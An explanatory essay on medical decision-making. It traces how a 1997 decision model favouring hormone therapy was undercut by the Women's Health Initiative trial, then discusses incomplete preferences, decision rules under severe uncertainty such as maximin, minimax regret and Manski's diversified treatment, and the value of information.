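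In 2024 Terdal supported a state bill to ban the use of QALYs in ranking treatments. By November 2025 the future of the list was in doubt. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025) describes preparations to move to clinical coverage guidelines and a campaign to prevent the move. Oregon has asked federal officials whether, under ordinary Medicaid rules, its expert commission could keep reviewing evidence and setting statewide coverage criteria. In 2026 it remains unclear how much of the list will survive. COHO reports a fear that without the list, politicians will decide what Medicaid covers, as they did when they stopped paying for transplants in 1987.

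## What happened after a decision model favoured hormone therapy for most postmenopausal women?

Millions of American women were already taking hormone therapy in 1997, when a decision model favoured wider use. Five years later, a large trial showed that the model's most important estimate was wrong.

Around menopause, a woman's ovaries make much less oestrogen, and she may have hot flushes, night sweats and poor sleep. Hormone therapy replaces the oestrogen. Women who have a womb usually also take a progestin, a synthetic form of progesterone, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. In the 1990s many women also took hormones to prevent heart disease and broken bones.

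### The 1997 model

In *Patient-specific decisions about hormone replacement therapy in postmenopausal women*, Col, Eckman and colleagues (1997) used a Markov model, which simulates patients moving between states of health. A simulated woman might start out well, develop heart disease some years later and eventually die of it, and her risk factors determined how likely each move was. The researchers ran the simulation with and without hormones and compared how long the women lived. Life expectancy was the only measure of value, so a year of sleepless nights counted as much as a year of good health.

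The physician Leon Speroff describes the model's inputs in *Computer Decision Analysis About Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*. The model followed two identical groups of healthy 50-year-olds until everyone had died. Col and her colleagues assumed that hormones cut the risk of coronary heart disease by 40% and of hip fracture by 54%, and raised the risk of breast cancer by up to 46% after five years.

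On these assumptions, nearly all women would live longer with hormones. The gain reached 41 months for those at high risk of heart disease and low risk of breast cancer, but half of the gain came only after ten years of treatment. Under the model, hormones were not advisable for women who had two close relatives with breast cancer and no risk factors for heart disease or hip fracture. Col and her colleagues estimated that fewer than 1% of healthy women around menopause would not benefit, and concluded that their analysis supported broader use.

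The modellers had tried to be cautious. Speroff noted that they deliberately chose data that would understate the benefits of hormone therapy, and he complained that they overstated the risk of breast cancer by ignoring three meta-analyses that found no added risk. But the result depended mainly on the therapy's effect on the heart, and the evidence for that effect came from observational studies, which compare women who chose hormones with women who did not.

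Women who choose hormones may be healthier to begin with. Nelson, Humphrey and colleagues (2002), in *Postmenopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy for Primary Prevention of Chronic Conditions*, pooled the studies and found 20% less heart disease among current users. In the studies that adjusted for social class, using measures such as education or income, they found no significant reduction. Much of the apparent protection was probably due to differences between the women who took hormones and those who did not.

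### What the randomised trial found

The Women's Health Initiative avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to hormones or placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reports the results for 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had a uterus. Of these, 8,506 took a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin, and 8,102 took a placebo.

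The trial was meant to last 8.5 years. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, its monitoring board recommended stopping it because the breast cancer results had crossed the limit for harm set in advance and the overall harms outweighed the benefits. The hazard ratio in the table is roughly the event rate on hormones divided by the rate on placebo.

| | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Hormones, per 10,000 women a year | Placebo, per 10,000 women a year | Difference |
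|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 37 | 30 | +7 |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 29 | 21 | +8 |
| Clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 38 | 30 | +8 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 10 | 15 | −5 |

The researchers weighed these against one another using a "global index", which counted the first time a woman had any of these six conditions, developed cancer of the womb lining or died of something else. By this count, hormones caused 19 extra events per 10,000 women a year. The death rate was about the same in both groups.

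The trial leaves some doubt about whether the tablets harmed the heart. Once the researchers allowed for having checked the data repeatedly, the interval for the heart disease hazard ratio widened to 0.85–1.97, which includes 1 (no effect). But the 1997 estimate of a 40% reduction corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.60, far below that interval. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the 1997 estimate, at least for women of the ages it enrolled, and weaker evidence that the tablets harmed the heart.

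Early stopping may have exaggerated the breast cancer figure, because that result ended the trial. Poor adherence had the opposite effect, since 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them at some point. When the researchers excluded events that occurred more than six months after a woman stopped complying, the hazard ratio rose to 1.49 for breast cancer and 1.51 for heart disease.

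### A wrong estimate and a missing benefit

The trial makes it possible to check the model's inputs one at a time. Applying the 1997 assumptions to the disease rates in the placebo group gives these changes per 10,000 women a year:

| | 1997 assumptions | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | −12 | +7 |
| Breast cancer | +14 | +8 |
| Hip fracture | −8 | −5 |
| Total | −6 | +10 |

The assumptions were too pessimistic about breast cancer and somewhat too optimistic about fractures, but the heart estimate was much further off. Overstating the risk of breast cancer did not make up for that error. Correcting the heart estimate alone changes the result from 6 fewer events to 13 more. This is only a rough check, since the model counted years of life, not events, and its women started at 50, while the trial's averaged 63.

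The model's other fault was that it judged treatment by life expectancy, which does not measure the symptom relief that most women who ask for hormones want. Correct probabilities would not have fixed this. In *Short-term menopausal hormone therapy for symptom relief*, Col, Weber and colleagues (2004) built a new model that included symptom relief. They simulated two years of oestrogen and progestin for 50-year-old women, took the effects on disease from the trial, and assumed that treatment reduced symptoms by 80%.

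Women without symptoms lost 1 to 3 months of life expectancy on hormone therapy, depending on their cardiovascular risk. Women with symptoms also lost some survival, but their quality-adjusted life expectancy rose by 3 to 4 months if the symptoms were mild and 7 to 8 months if they were severe. Treatment was worthwhile if symptoms lowered quality of life by at least 4% for women at low cardiovascular risk, or at least 12% for those at elevated risk.

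If treatment relieves 80% of a 12% loss of utility for 24 months, a woman gains the equivalent of 24 × 0.8 × 0.12, or about 2.3 months of full health. For a 4% loss, she gains about 0.8 months. These gains are close to the survival time lost to treatment. The 4% and 12% thresholds correspond to utilities of 0.96 and 0.88 for life with symptoms, and switching from a standard gamble to a rating scale could easily move a woman's score by more than the 0.08 between them. The 2004 model took its utilities from earlier publications, so a woman would still have to judge how bad her own symptoms were.

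Correcting only one of the two faults would still have led to bad advice. Adding symptom relief to the 1997 model without changing its estimate of the effect on heart disease would have made the case for hormones look even stronger. If the model had used the trial's results but still counted only length of life, it would probably have favoured going without hormones, even for a woman whose night sweats woke her every few hours.

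Something like the latter mistake followed the trial. The trial's index left out quality of life, and Rossouw and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed short-term treatment of symptoms. Even so, hormone use fell by 46% within six months, according to ScienceAlert's *FDA to Remove 'Black Box' Warnings From Menopause Hormone Therapy*. The Independent's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that prescriptions dropped among women of all ages, including those in the early stages of menopause.

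### How much of the harm belongs to the model?

The harm due to the model is the number of women who took hormones because of it, multiplied by the average harm to each. The trial provides a rough estimate of that average. Over 5.2 years, about 100 more women in every 10,000 on hormones had an event in the global index. If the model persuaded 100,000 similar women to take the tablets for that long, about 1,000 more of them would have had such an event. But nobody knows how many women the model persuaded, and the number may be small.

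In a 1995 survey cited by Nelson and colleagues, nearly 38% of postmenopausal women aged 50 to 75 were already taking hormones. In 1996 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended counselling all women around or after menopause about hormones. It found too little evidence to recommend for or against treating everyone, but listed the prevention of heart attacks among the probable benefits. *Use of Hormone Replacement Therapy in Washington State* (Saver, Taylor and Woods, 1999) describes growing numbers of American women using hormones for long-term prevention.

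All this drew on much the same observational research as the model. Even if Col and her colleagues had never published their model, doctors would have read the original studies, including a 1997 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that linked hormone therapy to lower mortality.

The model also seems to have attracted attention. Speroff expected it to affect doctors most, and thought the "less than 1%" estimate would help convince the remaining sceptics. Late that year an Argentine digest, *La terapia de reemplazo hormonal es beneficiosa* (1997), summarised the model under a headline to the effect that hormones benefit most women. Neither is evidence that any doctor prescribed differently as a result.

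Col objected to such readings. In *Latest on HRT* (1997), she said many people had taken a gain in life expectancy to mean that every woman should have hormones, and that she had explicitly rejected this in her paper. She called the decision highly individual. Her objection is fair, since a rule that counts only survival doesn't show how a woman should weigh survival against everything else. But the paper's abstract ended by supporting broader use, and a busy doctor might have read only the abstract.

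Some doctors were cautious at the time. The surgeon Susan Love argued in the same article that preventive treatments should meet a higher standard, and clinicians were already waiting for results from the Women's Health Initiative. In 1998 a smaller trial, in 2,763 women who already had heart disease, found that hormone therapy gave no overall protection and apparently increased risk during the first year. That result gave some reason to doubt the model's heart estimate.

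There is strong evidence that the 1997 model's recommendations on preventing disease with these tablets were bad, and good evidence that the tablets made some women ill. The evidence that the model caused many women to take them is weak. The model more likely added precise numbers in support of a practice that was already common.

### Age, timing and the new labels

Only a third of the women in the trial were in their fifties. Many had started hormones long after menopause, when their arteries may already have been diseased. This led researchers to propose the timing hypothesis, that hormones are safer for the heart if women start them soon after menopause.

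The trial's first report found no noteworthy differences by age in the effect on heart disease, stroke or clots, but later analyses have given the hypothesis some support. The Independent describes one from September 2025 that found no added risk of heart problems for women in their fifties, an added risk for those in their seventies, and an unclear result for those in their sixties. ScienceAlert reports that a 2017 follow-up found fewer deaths among the younger women who had taken hormones. But *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* cites a 2015 review that found no effect on deaths and a 2016 review that found no cardiovascular benefit.

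The timing hypothesis makes the 1997 model look somewhat better, because its simulated women started treatment at 50, but it is not enough to support the model's conclusion. An absence of added risk in a woman's fifties falls short of a 40% reduction, and half of the predicted gain came after ten years of treatment, when she would be in her sixties.

On 10 November, the American drug regulator, the FDA (2025), asked manufacturers to remove cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label. Information about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer stays elsewhere in the labels of systemic products, which act on the whole body. Systemic products with oestrogen alone also keep their boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. The new labels include advice to consider treatment for moderate to severe hot flushes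 in women who are under 60 or within ten years of menopause.

The FDA argued that too few women were getting treatment. About 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64 in 2020. Roughly a third of women around that age have moderate to severe hot flushes or night sweats, which would be about 14 million, but only about 2 million received a prescription for hormones that act on the whole body. The gap overstates the shortfall, because some of the other women could not take these hormones safely or did not want them, but it suggests that fear of hormones has left many women with symptoms that doctors could relieve.

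The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026 and three more, for oestrogen patches, on 30 October. It did not convene an advisory committee for the latest changes, and Yale researcher Reshma Ramachandran warned that they could make potential harms less visible, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The objection is weaker for low-dose vaginal oestrogen, which barely enters the bloodstream and carried the same warning even though the original trial never tested it.

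Doctors' advice has moved in the same direction. In October 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists strongly recommended hormones as a first choice for hot flushes and night sweats, with treatment starting before 60 or within ten years of menopause (summarised in HealthDay's *Is Hormone Therapy Right For Menopause Symptoms?*, 2026). This is close to the 2004 model's advice, since both recommend treatment because of symptoms and caution because of personal risk.

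In announcing the new labels, the US health department, HHS (2025), called the trial's increase in breast cancer statistically non-significant. The ordinary confidence interval, which just reached 1.00, supports that description, but the test statistic the researchers had planned to use for monitoring breast cancer went well past its limit. The department also said that women who start hormones early may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50%. Observational studies before the trial had suggested a 40% to 50% reduction in heart disease. *Acute coronary syndromes across the lifespan of women* notes that cardiologists still do not routinely recommend hormones for preventing heart disease.

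## How should one choose when utilities are known only within a range?

According to the 2004 hormone model, a woman at low cardiovascular risk should take hormones if her symptoms lower her quality of life by at least 4%. Suppose she can say only that the loss is between 2% and 10%. Her range falls on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't determine whether she should take them. Choosing hormones because the midpoint is 6% would rely on an estimate she never gave.

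Her vagueness could have two causes. She may have a definite view of how bad her symptoms are that neither she nor her doctor has managed to measure, in which case better questions could narrow the range. Or her preferences may be incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. The range may then already describe her preferences accurately.

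Incomplete preferences are easy to confuse with indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between a career in the military and a career as a priest. Someone who considered the two exactly equal would prefer the military if its salary rose slightly. Someone still just as undecided after the rise was not indifferent. But this test cannot distinguish incomplete preferences from ignorance, because a person who doesn't know which career is better for her usually still won't know after a small pay rise.

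Philosophers disagree about how to understand such cases. Some think that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that it is just hard to find out which. Others think that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, or that the options cannot be compared at all. Ruth Chang argues that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If there is an answer that is just hard to find, a doctor can treat it like any other uncertainty, by giving each possible utility function a probability and averaging. On the other views, there is no true utility function for those probabilities to be about.

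### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes complete preferences. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that, without this assumption, there is still at least one utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever a person prefers A to B. But the function also ranks options between which she has no preference, so a doctor who had only the function could not tell which of its rankings reflected her preferences.

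Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by replacing the single utility function with a set of them. They proved that a person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity if and only if some set of utility functions represents them. This means that she considers A at least as good as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If her preferences are complete, one function is enough.

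The patient with cancer of the larynx, who had to weigh her voice against extra years of life, might have the expected utilities below, which are invented. Surgery gives her the best chance of a long life but removes her larynx. A drug is less effective and does some damage to her voice. Waiting, with regular check-ups, preserves her voice the longest.

| | Length of life matters most (u₁) | Voice matters most (u₂) |
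|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 8 | 2 |
| Drug | 5 | 3 |
| Waiting | 4 | 4 |

Her set contains these two functions and every mixture of them. If u₁ has weight *w* and u₂ has weight 1 − *w*, surgery is worth 2 + 6*w*, the drug 3 + 2*w*, and waiting 4. No option is better than another under every function in the set, so she has no preference between any two of the three.

### Which options may she choose?

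Aumann suggested that a person may choose any option unless some other option is better under every function. Decision theorists call such options maximal, and all three options here are maximal. In 1974 the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, E-admissibility, which requires an option to have the highest expected utility under at least one function. Surgery and waiting both pass, since surgery is best when *w* is above 1/3 and waiting is best when it is below. The drug fails because it is never best. It beats surgery only when *w* is below 1/4, and waiting only when *w* is above 1/2.

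Levi would reject the drug because, whatever weight she gives to her voice, another treatment is better. A defender of the drug could answer that no single treatment is definitely better for her. Levi's case is stronger if she is willing to let chance decide. A 40% chance of surgery and a 60% chance of waiting has an expected utility of 5.6 under u₁ and 3.2 under u₂, so it beats the drug under every function. Few patients would want to choose a cancer treatment by lottery, but the calculation shows that the drug is a poor compromise. A better drug, worth 6.5 under u₁ and 3.5 under u₂, would pass Levi's test because it would be best whenever *w* was between 1/6 and 1/2.

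Both tests evaluate a gamble as a whole. The philosopher Caspar Hare has described a rule, deferentialism, that considers each way the gamble could turn out separately. Suppose a coin toss has already determined which of two hospitals will offer the patient surgery and which will offer waiting, and she has to pick a hospital without knowing the result. The northern one also has free parking. Under every function in her set, the northern hospital has a slightly higher expected utility, so both tests require her to choose it. Deferentialism lets her choose either, because however the coin fell, she would be comparing surgery with waiting, and free parking is too small a benefit to give her a preference between those. Still, she gains nothing by turning down the parking, and most people would probably take it.

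### Can someone exploit incomplete preferences?

The best-known argument that rational preferences must be complete is a version of the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off even though each trade seemed acceptable.

Suppose the patient is booked for surgery with an unusually skilled surgeon, worth 8.2 under u₁ and 2.2 under u₂. She gives up the booking to wait, which is permissible because she has no preference between the two. Later she switches from waiting to surgery with an ordinary surgeon, worth 8 and 2, again without a preference between the options. She now has something worse than she started with under every utility function. Clinics do not set out to exploit patients this way, but a patient who sees a series of doctors could end up in the same position by accident.

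One reply is that nothing forced the patient to make the trades. She could have refused them, whereas a person with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, wants to make each trade that harms her. Critics answer that a standard of rationality should rule out a sure loss, not merely allow people to avoid it.

Defenders can rule it out by adding the principle that one should never choose an option worse than one already turned down. The patient could then wait, but could not go on to accept the ordinary surgeon. The drawback is that her past affects what she may do now. A new patient with the same preferences and the same two options could choose the ordinary surgeon, although she could not. The dispute is mainly about whether this is a serious objection. People who think that only future consequences matter find the restriction arbitrary, while others point out that past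 promises also limit what a person may do.

She could also keep only the utility functions that justified her earlier choice. Waiting beats the skilled surgeon only if *w* is below 0.3, and the ordinary surgeon beats waiting only if *w* is above 1/3, so no function supports both trades. But each choice she makes this way can shrink her set of functions, and after enough of them she will act like someone with complete preferences, even though she was free to choose at the start. The money pump is a good reason for someone with incomplete preferences to have a policy for a series of choices, but a weaker reason to invent a ranking she doesn't have.

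### Rules that pick one option

Maximality and E-admissibility can leave several options open, but the patient still has to choose one. Three common rules narrow the choice further. Maximin chooses the option with the highest minimum utility. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The simplest rule gives u₁ and u₂ equal weight and chooses the option with the highest average.

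| | Lowest utility | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Drug | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Waiting | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under maximin, she should wait. Under minimax regret, she should have surgery, because surgery can leave her at most 2 worse off than waiting (if her voice matters most, waiting is worth 4 and surgery 2), whereas waiting can leave her 4 worse off than surgery. The equal average also favors surgery. Including mixtures of u₁ and u₂ would not change the first two columns, since an option's lowest utility and largest regret always occur at u₁ or u₂.

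These answers depend on a choice of scale that has nothing to do with the patient. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If we multiply u₂ by three, surgery is worth 8 and 6, the drug 5 and 9, and waiting 4 and 12.

| | Lowest utility | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Drug | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Waiting | 4 | 4 | 8 |

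Now minimax regret picks the drug, which is not best under any function, and the equal average picks waiting. Maximin changes too, from waiting to surgery. Maximality and E-admissibility give the same results as before, because they compare options under only one function at a time.

All three rules require someone to decide how much a unit of u₁ is worth in units of u₂. Maximin requires more, because adding 10 to every value of u₂ would also switch its choice to surgery, without changing what the other two rules choose. Health economists fix the scale by setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone, which assumes that the gap between death and full health matters equally under both functions. Another convention would set the worst of the three treatments at 0 and the best at 1 under each function. Minimax regret would then pick the drug, and surgery and waiting would tie on average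 utility. Evidence about how strongly the patient feels might show which scale is right if she has a true utility function, but if her preferences are incomplete, there may be no right scale to find.

### Is maximin too cautious?

Even on an agreed scale, maximin ranks options only by their worst case. If surgery were worth 800 under u₁ instead of 8, waiting would still be the maximin choice.

Maximin can even pick an option that is never best. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example with three bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. The first pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, the second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and the third pays 2.35 either way. Their lowest expected values are 1.20, 2.28 and 2.35, so maximin picks the third. But the first bet is worth more than 2.35 if the chance of heads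 is below 41%, and the second is worth more than 2.35 if it is above 35%, so at least one of them always has a higher expected value than the third.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a milder rule, which takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases. With the original table, the patient should have surgery if she gives the best case more than a third of the weight. Another rule averages each option's best estimate and worst case, weighting the estimate by the chooser's confidence in it. If her best estimate is midway between the best and worst cases, she should choose surgery only if her confidence is more than two-thirds. Both rules allow moderate caution, but someone has to choose the number that determines how cautious to be.

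According to *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when there is a plausible threat of significant harm, decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, and they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The larynx patient probably doesn't meet the last condition, since under u₁, surgery is worth twice as much as waiting.

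### Does minimax regret depend on irrelevant options?

An option's regret depends on what else is available, so adding a treatment that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a clinic begins to offer an experimental therapy that is excellent for the voice but shortens life. Its utility is 1 under u₁ and 8 under u₂, which makes the regret of every other treatment much larger under u₂. The largest regrets become 6 for surgery, 5 for the drug, 4 for waiting and 7 for the new therapy. To minimize her largest regret, the patient should now choose waiting instead of surgery, even though she should not choose the new therapy.

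The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. A defender can answer that regret is meant to measure how bad a mistake is, and that ignoring her voice is a worse mistake now that a treatment could protect it so well. But this makes the advice depend on which treatments a doctor happens to list, and a doctor who wanted the patient to wait could add the experimental therapy for that purpose. Maximin and the equal average avoid the problem because they score each option separately.

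One advantage of minimax regret over maximality is that it gives an answer. It also never picks an option that maximality rules out, because an option that is better than another under every utility function has a smaller maximum regret too. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, prove this for ranges of probabilities and extend the rule to shortlists, for people who want a few options. In their example with five options, the best single choice is not on the best shortlist of two. A shortlist is judged by how much the chooser might lose by leaving the other options off it, so two options that make up for each other's weaknesses can do better than a list built around the safest one. The same could happen when a doctor offers patients a short list of treatments.

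### Acting on an estimate as if it were true

Ranges of probabilities raise the same difficulties as ranges of utilities. The economist Charles Manski has argued for decades that researchers hide such ranges by reporting a single figure, which decision-makers then treat as the truth. He calls the decision-makers' practice as-if optimisation.

Suppose an old treatment succeeds in 50% of patients. In a trial of a new one, 30 patients out of 100 recover, 20 do not, and researchers lose touch with the other 50. The new treatment's success rate in the trial could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the missing patients recovered, to 80%, if they all did. Researchers often assume that missing patients are like the rest, which gives 30 out of 50, or 60%, and a doctor using that figure will switch to the new treatment. If the researchers instead count missing patients as failures, the rate is 30%, and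 the doctor will keep the old treatment.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that the first of these assumptions is rarely credible when patients drop out of a trial. A trial ten times as large with the same proportion missing would leave the range just as wide. Shrinkage would not help either, because it corrects for noise. Manski recommends reporting the whole range that the data and well-supported assumptions allow, even when it is wide. Stronger assumptions would narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible.

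Manski makes a related criticism of the way trials usually guide treatment. By convention, doctors keep the old treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no better. Researchers typically accept a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real improvement. He points out that the theory of testing gives no reason for these numbers, and that the test does not account for how much patients would lose from each kind of mistake. The size of the loss matters because a small chance of a large loss can be worse than a larger chance of a trivial one.

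Acting on an estimate can still work well for some decisions. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) evaluates the practice by its largest regret. In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, the treatment threshold is 50%, and the only evidence is whether one similar patient fell ill. Treating that one result as certain has a largest regret of 1/16, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest regret is 1/2 if the doctor ignores the result and always makes the same choice, and 1/4 if the doctor decides at random. But if the threshold is below about 17% or above about 83%, a suitable fixed choice does better than relying on one patient's result. Many medical thresholds, including the 9% in the earlier example, are below 17%.

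### Dividing patients between two treatments

If the old treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the new one between 30% and 80%, the better choice under maximin is the old treatment. Under minimax regret it is the new one, because its largest possible regret is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the old. A health service with many patients could also divide them between the two treatments.

| Share given the new treatment | Regret if it succeeds in 80% | Regret if it succeeds in 30% | Largest regret |
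|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a share *z* of patients gets the new treatment, the regret is 0.3(1 − *z*) when the new treatment is as good as possible and 0.2*z* when it is as bad as possible. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *z* = 0.6. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives the general formula. If W is the known success rate of the old treatment, and L and U are the lowest and highest possible rates for the new one, the share is

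*z* = (U − W)/(U − L)

This share is always more than 0% and less than 100% when either treatment might be the better one. A health service that assigned probabilities to the possible success rates and maximised the expected number of successes would usually give everyone the same treatment. For example, if it considered every rate from 30% to 80% equally likely, the average would be 55%, and all patients would get the new treatment.

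Manski illustrates the ethical problem with an invented disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes without effective treatment. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment will save either everyone or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population will certainly save half. If the two treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is the same either way, so the argument for dividing the population is that it rules out everyone dying. Manski thinks either choice is reasonable. The case for dividing the population is much stronger if a second wave of infection is coming, because the survivors of the first will show which treatment works.

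The main objection to dividing similar patients at random between treatments is that they should all get the same one. Random division gives everyone the same chance of each treatment, but some will do worse than others only because of luck. Manski replies that societies already accept this in random tax audits, jury service and military draft lotteries. Doctors accept it in randomised trials, provided the evidence does not show which treatment is better. Under minimax regret, patients are divided in the same situation.

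The comparison with trials is limited, because people in a trial have agreed to take part. A health service that divided all its patients at random would need their consent or a good reason to do without it. It could instead let patients choose, which might also divide them between the treatments, though probably not 60 to 40. The results would then be harder to interpret, since the patients who chose the new treatment might differ from the others.

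Dividing patients between two treatments also has practical limits. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) makes an exception for large fixed costs, such as two sets of equipment and training. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows that a hospital that had to treat everyone alike would use the treatment that would otherwise have had the larger share. Here that is the new treatment, and giving it to everyone would raise the largest regret from 0.12 to 0.20. Someone has to judge whether equal treatment justifies that increase.

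### Severe uncertainty in medical ethics

Philosophers call uncertainty severe when decision-makers cannot assign precise probabilities to all the relevant outcomes. Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve begin *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (2018) with the British government's decision about a new strain of flu in 2009. The government could spend £1.2 billion, 1% of that year's health budget, on measures that included antiviral drugs and vaccine for the whole population, or it could spend much less and keep only a limited supply.

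Rowe and Voorhoeve think it is permissible to be averse to such uncertainty and to give something up to avoid it, according to the abstract in Virginia Tech's *Thomas Rowe Publishes in Philosophy & Public Affairs* (2018). A doctor might, for instance, prefer a treatment that cures 50% of patients to a new one that cures between 20% and 80%, even if the old one has slightly worse side effects. The argument is that nobody has to invent a precise probability that the evidence doesn't support, and a person with only a range may reasonably give more weight to its worse end.

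Critics reply that this attitude leads to inconsistent choices. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense only if they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think black is more likely than red. Defenders accept that no single probability of black fits both choices and see this as a reason to use ranges.

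Caution can also conflict with equality. In the x-pox case, a cautious planner has a reason to give half the population each treatment, because the number of survivors is then certain, while a planner who dislikes inequality has a reason to give everyone the same treatment, so that they all live or die together. *How we ought to choose when uncertainty aversion conflicts with avoiding inequality* (Jantgen 2021) argues that when the two concerns conflict, even cautious people should choose as if they were not averse to uncertainty and decide according to how much they dislike inequality. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian 2020) applies Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory to choices in health and challenges its central principle with a two-stage version of Ellsberg's example.

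Many public health bodies use a precautionary principle, which usually means waiting until they know more about possible harms. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* recommends considering it for drug risks that nobody can yet quantify, such as rare effects that appear after years of treatment. But the worst case of waiting can also be terrible. *Whose burden, whose benefit* discusses giving the antibiotic azithromycin to whole communities in poor countries, which prevents child deaths but may encourage resistant bacteria. Withholding the drug because the long-term harm is uncertain would deny these communities a large and proven benefit. Maximin would not automatically favor withholding it either, because maximin compares the worst case of giving the drug with the worst case of withholding it.

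When the decision concerns one patient, Makins (2023) argues in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* that doctors should defer to the patient's attitude to risk rather than their own, for the same reasons that they defer to the patient's view of the outcomes. Doing so respects autonomy, and what patients want is usually a good guide to what is good for them. Makins adds that the attitude should be one the patient endorses. Someone who always plays safe but wishes she were bolder would not want her doctor to choose as cautiously as she does.

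Makins writes about risk in general, but the argument also applies to the larynx patient. If she endorses being very cautious, that is a reason to let her wait, and if she would rather limit what she might regret, that is a reason to operate. The argument doesn't solve the problem of scale, and her attitude to risk may be no more settled than her attitude to losing her voice.

It is hardest to defer to patients when they cannot speak. *Deciding Under Uncertainty* concerns patients with dangerously high pressure inside the skull that does not respond to treatment. An intervention may save such a patient's life but leave them disabled, and it is very hard to predict how they will adapt or what they will think of the result. Healthy people tend to underestimate quality of life with a disability, so relatives and doctors may set the whole range of utilities too low. Deciding by the lowest utility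 in that range would make the error worse, and they could let someone die who would have been glad to live.

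## When is it worth paying for a better utility estimate before acting?

If a patient can speak for herself, her doctor can learn more by asking her questions before they choose a treatment. But asking takes time, and questions about death and disability can be tiring or upsetting. Decision theorists weigh these drawbacks against the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing.

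Suppose one of the larynx patient's two possible utility functions is correct, but neither she nor her doctor knows which. Surgery is worth 8 to her if length of life matters most and 2 if her voice does, while waiting is worth 4 either way. If the two are equally likely, surgery has an expected utility of 5, so she should choose it if she has to decide now. If she could find out first, she would have surgery in one case and wait in the other, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The difference of 1 is the expected value of perfect information, so finding out is worthwhile only if its drawbacks, measured on the same scale, total less than 1.

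In symbols, if θ is the unknown utility function and U(a, θ) is the expected utility of option *a* under it, then

EVPI = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

Each maximum is over the options, and each average is over the possible utility functions. The result also equals the average regret of the choice she would make now. Surgery has a regret of 0 if length of life matters most to her and 2 if her voice does, which averages to 1.

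The calculation requires a common scale for the two utility functions. It also assumes that the patient already has a preference between the options that could be discovered, which isn't true if her preferences are incomplete. A careful conversation might still help her form a view, but the formula can't be used to value that benefit.

### When the answer could not change the choice

The value of asking depends on how close the decision is. If there is a one in three chance that length of life matters most, surgery and waiting have equal expected utility, and perfect information is worth 1.33, its maximum in this example. If the chance is nine in ten, the information is worth only 0.2, because without it she would choose surgery and be wrong one time in ten.

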